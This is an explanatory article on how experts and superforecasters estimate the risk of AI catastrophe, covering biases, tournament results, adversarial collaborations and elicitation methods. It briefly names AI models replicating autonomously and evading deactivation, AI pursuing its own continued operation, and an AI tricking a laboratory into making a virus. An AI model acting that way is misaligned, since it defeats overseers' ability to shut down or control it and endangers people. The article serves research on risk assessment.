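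Estimates tend to rise when someone lists the ways an event could happen. Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 as part of their support theory. On average, Stanford students estimated a 58% probability that a death was due to natural causes. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates added up to 73%. Similarly, people will probably give higher probabilities for AI catastrophe if a survey first mentions engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

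People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a "fault tree", a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Participants attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Other participants saw a version without several of the main branches, including the ignition system. Their share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. A forecaster may therefore underestimate the risk of an AI disaster by overlooking ways it could happen, or overestimate it by overlooking safeguards.

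Adding vivid detail to a scenario can raise people's estimate of its probability even when it should lower it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events that might happen the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both an invasion and the same break in relations. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

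Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The Poland experiment is especially relevant to AI because it involved professionals and probabilities below 1%. A detailed story about an AI system that designs a virus and tricks a laboratory into making it may seem more likely than the bare claim that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. An equally detailed story about governments preventing the disaster would push estimates down.

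The effects in these experiments were much smaller than the differences between published estimates of AI risk. Listing natural causes of death raised the students' estimate by a factor of about 1.3, and adding the invasion raised the forecasters' estimate by a factor of about 3.4, whereas estimates of AI extinction differ by factors of hundreds of thousands. Several of these biases can also push the same person's estimate in opposite directions, so people who know about them still can't tell whether their own estimate is too high or too low.

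### Expecting to be more worried later

In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people can also accept an argument about AI in the abstract while their gut feelings may not reflect it until they see a powerful system for themselves. He argues that if they can foresee that more capable systems will make them more worried, they should be more worried now.

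His argument rests on a rule of probability. A coherent person's present credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

credence now = sum of (probability of each finding × credence after that finding)

For example, suppose someone has a 1% credence in human extinction from AI. They also think there is a 30% chance that AI will be doing nearly all AI research within five years, and that their credence would then rise to 10%. Their present credence should be at least 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, even if they would feel completely safe in every other case. To stay at 1%, they have to give that development a lower probability or expect it to worry them less. In general, someone at 1% can expect at most a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will ever raise their credence to 10%.

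But a person can consistently think that they might become more worried. Someone whose estimate is 1% can think there is a 5% chance it will rise to 10%, as long as they think it will otherwise fall to about 0.53%. The most likely outcome is then that they become slightly less worried.

The sceptics in the institute's follow-up study were in a similar position. They gave about a 1% chance that an independent body would conclude by 2030 that AI models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Such a finding would raise their probability of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to about 1%. These numbers are consistent, because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely that its absence would lower their probability only to about 0.09%.

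The rule applies only to changes of mind that a person would regard as justified. Someone who expects a disaster film to frighten them next week has no reason to be frightened today, because the film is not evidence. Whether Carlsmith's argument applies to someone therefore depends on why a new AI system would worry them. If they had expected it to be less capable, its abilities are evidence, and the averaging rule limits how much they can expect to change their mind. If the system is exactly as capable as they had predicted, they have learned little, so either they were not worried enough before or they are too worried afterwards, and the rule doesn't show which.

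The rule also applies to people who are already very worried. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, is sure that the next few years will reassure them, and thinks they would be right to feel reassured should lower their estimate now.

### Exercises and training

Comparing a catastrophe with familiar risks can help people give numbers they believe. Morris suggests, for instance, showing forecasters the risk of a lightning strike and asking whether their own estimate is higher or lower. Someone who gives AI extinction by 2100 a one-in-a-million chance is rating it about a third as likely as a given person dying from lightning in their lifetime, and may realise that they don't believe this. In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent proposes asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then a more exact figure. The comparisons should include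 common events as well as rare ones, or they may anchor the estimates.

Forecasters can also check their answers against each other. The tournament's medians for 2100 imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, though these figures are rough because they are ratios of medians. Anyone with similar numbers can ask whether a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has about a one-in-five chance of killing nearly everyone.

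Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the post, suspects that many people who forecast extinction are imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. A loss of 99.99% would still leave about 800,000 people, far more than the tournament's limit of 5,000. He suggests also asking about several intermediate levels of loss, to show forecasters how much worse a disaster has to get to cause extinction.

A similar check is to convert forecasts for different deadlines into annual risks. The superforecasters' medians for AI extinction imply an average risk of about 0.00001% a year up to 2030, 0.0015% a year from then until 2050, and 0.007% a year from 2050 to 2100. The roughly 120-fold jump after 2030 may be reasonable if powerful AI arrives in the 2030s, but a forecaster might not notice it without working out the annual figures. Like other tests of coherence, these checks can't show whether the overall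 level of risk is right.

Calibration training has improved forecasts of ordinary events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training in probability corrected cognitive biases over a two-year contest. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four years of the same programme. But those questions were about events such as elections and conflicts, and forecasters soon learned the answers.

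Training seems to help less with surprises. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities, so only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside. Feedback nearly halved the misses, but they were still about ten times as common as they should have been. People can overestimate a rare event that someone has described to them and still leave too little room for outcomes they haven't considered.

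It is also possible to correct the forecasts without retraining the forecasters. Han and Budescu build on a formula that raises the odds to a power, written γ:

corrected odds = (original odds)^γ

A forecast of 1% becomes about 0.1% with a γ of 1.5, about 0.01% with a γ of 2, and about 9% with a γ of 0.5. Researchers can choose the γ that would have made past forecasts most accurate, but they have no scored forecasts of AI catastrophe. A value that works for elections or inflation might make these forecasts worse.

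None of this evidence shows that calibration training carries over to events as rare as human extinction from AI may be. In 2023 the institute planned to study this directly by checking whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and testing their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers can determine the right answer. Good results would show that people can learn to tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 chance when they have the necessary information. But with AI, forecasters would still have to decide what information is relevant and how the world works.

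## Does expertise or a forecasting record show whose estimate to trust?

People who can't calibrate their own intuitions about AI catastrophe might defer to AI experts, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who have shown that they can turn evidence into accurate probabilities. The two groups' median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, so the choice matters. Some of the short-range questions in the 2022 tournament have now been resolved, and the results provide some evidence about which group to trust.

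### Accuracy over the first three years

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute graded forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. These covered topics such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters did almost exactly as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have placed it at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

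In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule would also have been correct about AI catastrophe so far, and would remain correct until one happened.

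If good forecasters tended to share a view of the long-term risk, that would be a reason to adopt it. The institute therefore divided participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but those who were best at predicting real events did not.

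The study could have missed a weak relationship, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. But the results give neither side much reason to claim that the best forecasters agree with it.

Some forecasters with good records disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues report that several of the worried participants in the institute's 2023 follow-up study had strong public records on short-range questions. In a forum discussion linked to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, readers noted a large gap between the superforecasters' estimates and those of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters. One commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but warned that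 the two groups had answered somewhat different questions.

### Who foresaw the pace of AI progress?

The overall tie conceals a difference on AI. For four milestones, the institute reported how much probability each group had given to what then happened:

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
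| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

MATH is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so both groups' dates were too late, but the experts were closer.

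Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this should count. Suppose someone initially trusts both groups equally about the pace of AI. Each milestone multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by the figure in the last column. If the four milestones were independent, the odds would rise to about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they are far from independent. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are only about 2 or 4 to 1.

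The experts' advantage may also come partly from expecting technology in general to advance quickly. The same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

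Newer forecasts suggest that superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI progress that the institute's LEAP panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates this length as the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

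On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median. The forecasters had expected the record to roughly double in eight months, but it did so in less than three weeks. The superforecasters' median forecast for when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

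The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he hasn't, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

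### What a mistake about progress implies about risk

Whether these misjudgements should change someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on the reasons for that estimate. Two people could both put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% for different reasons. The first gives powerful AI only a 1% chance of arriving by then, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. The second gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving, but thinks safeguards and human resistance would keep the risk of catastrophe to about 0.11% if it did.

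If both then learn that AI is advancing much faster than they expected, the first person might raise the chance of arrival to 10%, which would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The second could raise the chance of arrival to 99% and still be at about 0.1%. An AI's high score on a mathematics test is no evidence about whether governments would impose controls in time or whether an AI could reach people in remote places. It would affect the second person's estimate only if they had been counting on several decades to prepare.

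The sceptics in the follow-up study mostly resembled the second person. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. But they expected AI to take much longer to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median date of 2450 compared with the worried group's 2045. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

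The sceptics gave low estimates for this century partly because they expected slow change, mainly in the period after AI overtakes people at most mental work. Benchmark results from the 2020s are weak evidence about that period.

### Forecasts over several decades

Most evidence about forecasting skill covers short periods. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the average question in one large set of superforecasters' predictions stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period more than 130 times as long.

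Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, respond to the charge that the superforecasting programme presents its tournaments as a way to assess tail risks, and deny that this was ever the programme's purpose. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, similarly concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-range substitutes for the long-range outcome are hard to find.

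Many old predictions can't be used to measure long-range forecasting skill. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to grade. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody collects the relevant statistics decades later.

The study by Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 is a rare exception. Specialists and generalists estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes in national borders. The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly but not too rarely, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. This excluded questions that were hopeless to predict, such as who would be president of the United States 25 years later, and questions that were too easy, such as whether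 Iceland would build a bomb.

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not border changes. On subjects where expertise gave no advantage in short-range forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon grew. Rosenberg and colleagues add that on some of these questions, experts' 25-year forecasts were still more accurate than projections from past frequencies. These results are more encouraging than Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of one to five years, in which specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields.

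The specialists' advantage depended on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if certain events had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Similarly, one rare event, or its narrow avoidance, could decide who appeared to be the better forecaster in any long-range contest between people who fear AI and people who don't.

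Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a flawed probability scale, and that their forecasters had little time to think. The questions were an afterthought to a larger project because they had not expected to find any skill at 25 years. AI catastrophe also differs from the subjects they chose, because it has never happened and many forecasters put its probability far below 5%. Specialist knowledge helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not borders, and nobody knows which of the two AI catastrophe more closely resembles.

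### Two attempts to settle the matter by debate

If neither credentials nor records identify the better estimate, discussion may not settle the disagreement either. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters debated for four months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and neither group moved the other much. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten.

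Some readers blamed the format. Participants had to cover a dozen other subjects as well as AI, and many of them might never have seen the main arguments about AI extinction. So in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller, more intensive exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

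The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of this second group.

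Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates.

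The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

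The two groups also disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. The worried group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave a median of 1%.

The participants may have needed longer. Ezra Karger, who helped run the study, raised this objection in his interview with 80,000 Hours, but said he didn't think there was any evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. The researchers judged that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found an important gap. When the sceptics described the worried group's position, they left out the first point that group made in its own defence, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

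Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came to see more precisely where each theory held. The survey covers only people who finished a project, so it may overstate the method's success. Scholars in other fields can often run a new experiment together, whereas participants in the AI study had to wait until 2030 for most of their evidence.

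### The search for a decisive question

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the team turned roughly 11 of the most promising into questions and gave participants about ten minutes for each. Four went on to a longer round, with about an hour per question. For every crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030 and what their probability of existential catastrophe would be if it did.

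The researchers then calculated how much the answer to each question could be expected to change someone's mind. In their example of a fairly informative question, a worried person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. That development would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative as this one.

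The answer to a question can inform both sides without, on average, bringing them closer. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give some discovery a 50% chance. The discovery would move them to 30% and 1.5%, and its absence would move them to 10% and 0.5%. The gap would be 28.5 percentage points with the discovery and 9.5 without it, which averages to the original 19. Two people with coherent credences can expect an answer to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely that answer is. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so they had little of this kind of disagreement.

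One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI models could replicate autonomously and evade deactivation. The sceptics considered such a finding very unlikely, and the worried group would become less worried if several more years of progress produced none. For the median pairing of a sceptic with a worried participant, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%.

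The two groups also differed on which questions were cruxes, meaning that the answers would change their estimates. The worried group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue human goals. Another was whether there would be a long war between major powers, perhaps because it could speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux, which is another reason not to expect benchmark results to settle the argument.

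One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of important new evidence, though it might also be conformity.

### Explanations for the lasting disagreement

The sceptics started from how slowly the world has changed in the past, and the worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species. These assumptions affected what each group accepted as evidence. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful for forecasting, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

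Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it would happen, so their case will always have more steps than their opponents'. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that if an argument can't persuade skilled forecasters to assign even a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general presumption against such arguments.

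The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that catastrophe is the outcome that needs a long argument. The worried group thought that survival did, because it required many things to go right. Each side could therefore see the other as relying on a chain of doubtful steps. If the sceptics never fully understood the worried group's point, the fact that they didn't change their minds is weaker evidence.

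Karger and colleagues offer another explanation for why the tournament's participants did not converge. They argue that the persistent disagreement would be puzzling among ideal Bayesians, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

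The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable. Someone with that belief should give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The choice of measure also affects what counts as extreme. The gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction was much wider for 2030 than for 2100 as a ratio, but far wider for 2100 in percentage points. If people are freer to seek confirmation when feedback is far off, that applies equally to sceptics, so it isn't evidence of which group is closer to the truth.

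Recruitment probably explains part of the gap. The 2023 study chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% shows how far apart two selected groups can remain, but doesn't represent experts in general. Many of the worried participants were recruited through a funder and a community that already took AI risk seriously. People in such a community may reinforce each other's fears, and those who work on a danger have a professional interest in it being seen as important. Tetlock and colleagues raised the same possibility about specialists in nuclear proliferation, but noted that experts who keep giving false alarms also lose credibility.

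The worried group could still be right. Some people join a field because they examined its arguments and found them convincing. The sceptics also came from a particular community, one in which predictions that little will change have often been correct.

The remaining explanation is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, about two thirds of them academics. One of the survey's questions concerned "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives this 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match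 the detailed results.)

People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity explains little of the variation in opinion. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variance in that belief.

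It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes people more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field tested this by giving participants one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of whether reading the safety literature could change someone's mind.

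Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. These results measure agreement with statements, so they can't show how much familiarity would change anyone's probability of catastrophe.

The 2023 study is a stronger test of the same idea, though it included only 11 sceptics. They typically spent 80 hours reading the case for concern, questioning specialists and debating people who accepted it, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may still explain why some AI researchers dismiss the risk, but it can't explain much of the scepticism of people who have studied the case for that long.

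## How should experts be asked?

Survey organisers can't tell in advance which experts are right about AI catastrophe, but they can avoid adding errors of their own. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probability estimates from people. Engineers and scientists have used it for decades to assess hazards with short records, such as reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions.

### Delphi: anonymous rounds

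In an ordinary meeting, people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, uses anonymous rounds to let experts learn from one another without that pressure.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. They gave their first answers in September 2025. In October they saw histograms of the panel's answers and other participants' anonymized comments, and could revise their own answers. They did the same in November with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

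This kind of feedback can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question. Researchers can also use the comments to identify questions that failed. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the study's scale of harm had no category for it. The comments showed that experts had interpreted the question in different ways, so Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

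Agreement after several rounds doesn't prove that a panel is right, since people may move towards the majority even when answers are anonymous. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers, so someone who left an answer alone may have been convinced of it or just busy. The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm, and the researchers concluded that Delphi exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them.

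Delphi has a better record on questions with checkable answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999. In 12 of 16 comparisons, Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people who had not seen each other's views. They were less accurate in two and tied in two.

### Cooke's method: test questions with known answers

Delphi normally gives every participant an equal say. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests the experts first. They answer about ten questions from their own field whose true values the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value that they think has a 5% chance of exceeding the truth, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low value, 45% between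 the low and middle, 45% between the middle and high, and 5% above the high.

Cooke measures how far an expert's results depart from those shares:

D = 2N × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

Here N is the number of questions, p is the expected share of true values in an interval, and s is the actual share. The expert's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would by chance get a D at least as large as the expert's.

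Suppose two volcanologists, Maria and Tom, each answer ten test questions. Nine of the true values fall inside Maria's ranges, five below her middle value and four above it, and the tenth is above her high value. Her D is about 1.5 and her score is 0.68. Only four true values fall inside Tom's ranges, two on each side of his middle value. Of the other six, three are below his low value and three are above his high value. His D is about 15 and his score is 0.002, so he is almost certainly overconfident.

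Experts could protect their accuracy scores by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores them on how narrow their ranges are. He multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight in the final estimate, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

Scientists used this method during the long eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Weighting experts by performance usually gave better results than weighting them equally. Reputation is a poor substitute for such tests. In 2011 Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on the ranking, but it was a poor guide to their performance. In the University of Cambridge's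 *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Burgman argue that policymakers should examine expert estimates as critically as they examine data.

It is hard to find test questions that resemble the question of AI catastrophe. Organisers could ask about benchmark scores or investment in computer chips, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. If that also holds for other panels, weighting experts by their test scores would barely change the overall estimate. Ten questions are also too few to show whether someone can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 chance.

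### Reciprocal scoring: predicting each other's forecasts

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for deadlines after 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for two independent teams of skilled forecasters. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, their best prediction of that team's answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

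The method works only if forecasters expect others to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can answer zero without work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could settle on any of these numbers, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to get the same result, they can win only by answering 500 million.

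Reciprocal scoring can also give people a reason to hide what they believe. Suppose the payment is $100 minus $1 for every squared percentage point of error. A forecaster believes that AI extinction has a 10% chance but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If the forecaster is right about the other team, the payments are:

| Forecaster's answer | Distance from the other team's median | Payment |
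|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | $100 − $64 = $36 |
| 2% | 0 points | $100 |

The forecaster therefore does best by answering 2%, even if 10% is the better estimate. If most people on both teams reason this way, they can all end up answering 2% without most of them believing it.

Larger teams help when the problem is missing information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an important article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they will all miss it. But a larger team won't correct a bias that most of its members share.

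In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, and another for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The two incentivized groups did almost equally well, and both beat the control group. When the researchers graded full ranges instead of single best guesses, the group rewarded for being close to the truth did slightly better.

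Superforecasters are good at this kind of short-range question, so someone who matches their answers will usually be close to the truth. Matching their answers may not work as well for AI catastrophe. Even over a few months, skilled forecasters can agree with each other and be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 and the effects of 13 policy options. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

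In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the difference averaged only about 15%. A 2022 report by Karger and colleagues suggests asking people for both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's forecast. The forecaster in the example could then answer 10% to the first question and 2% to the second. The team would get feedback on the 2% within days, but nobody would know for decades whether the 10% was reasonable.

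### The LEAP correction

It is easy to mistake a forecast of what other people will think for a forecast of what will happen. The institute made this mistake in the LEAP report it corrected in 2025, which gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. The organisers had actually asked experts what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, and 23% was the average answer. They asked about a vote because no single measurement could show which scenario had come true.

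Two experts could both answer 23% and still disagree about the chance of rapid progress. One might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and 77% will choose another, so it has almost no chance of winning the vote. The other might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

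To get a probability, the organisers could have asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

### Writing the question

A good forecasting question specifies the harm, the deadline and who will decide whether it happened. Without these details, as in "Will AI cause a disaster?", people could disagree about the answer even after the event. The question should also specify how large a part AI must play, since a terrorist might use a chatbot for some steps of making a virus and do the rest without it.

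Asking about several levels of harm gives more information than asking about one. Someone might give a 10% chance that AI will kill a million people, 1% that it will kill 800 million and 0.1% that it will cause extinction. Each set of levels should measure only one kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues combined several kinds at each level. They put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledge that it might be closer to 100 million. Their scale also had no level for a loss of $50 billion, which was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

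Asking about several deadlines is useful for the same reason, and the nearer ones give forecasters some feedback. Karger and colleagues recommend adding short-range questions about early warning signs. The best ones are closely related to the long-range outcome but not to each other, so each provides separate information.

Conditional questions can mislead anyone who uses them to choose a policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without a licensing law and 5% with one, and if it isn't, at zero. The forecaster also expects governments to pass the law in 80% of the dangerous cases but only 10% of the safe ones. The forecaster's probability of catastrophe is then about 3.3% if the law passes and 0.5% if it doesn't. These answers make the law look harmful, although the forecaster believes it would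 halve the risk.

Experts may give a higher probability of catastrophe if a law regulating AI passes than if it doesn't, even if they think the law reduces the risk, because the law is more likely to pass when AI is dangerous. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when a pandemic is severe. They propose asking forecasters for a baseline estimate and then for a second one that assumes the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. The difference between the two is the forecaster's estimate of the policy's effect.

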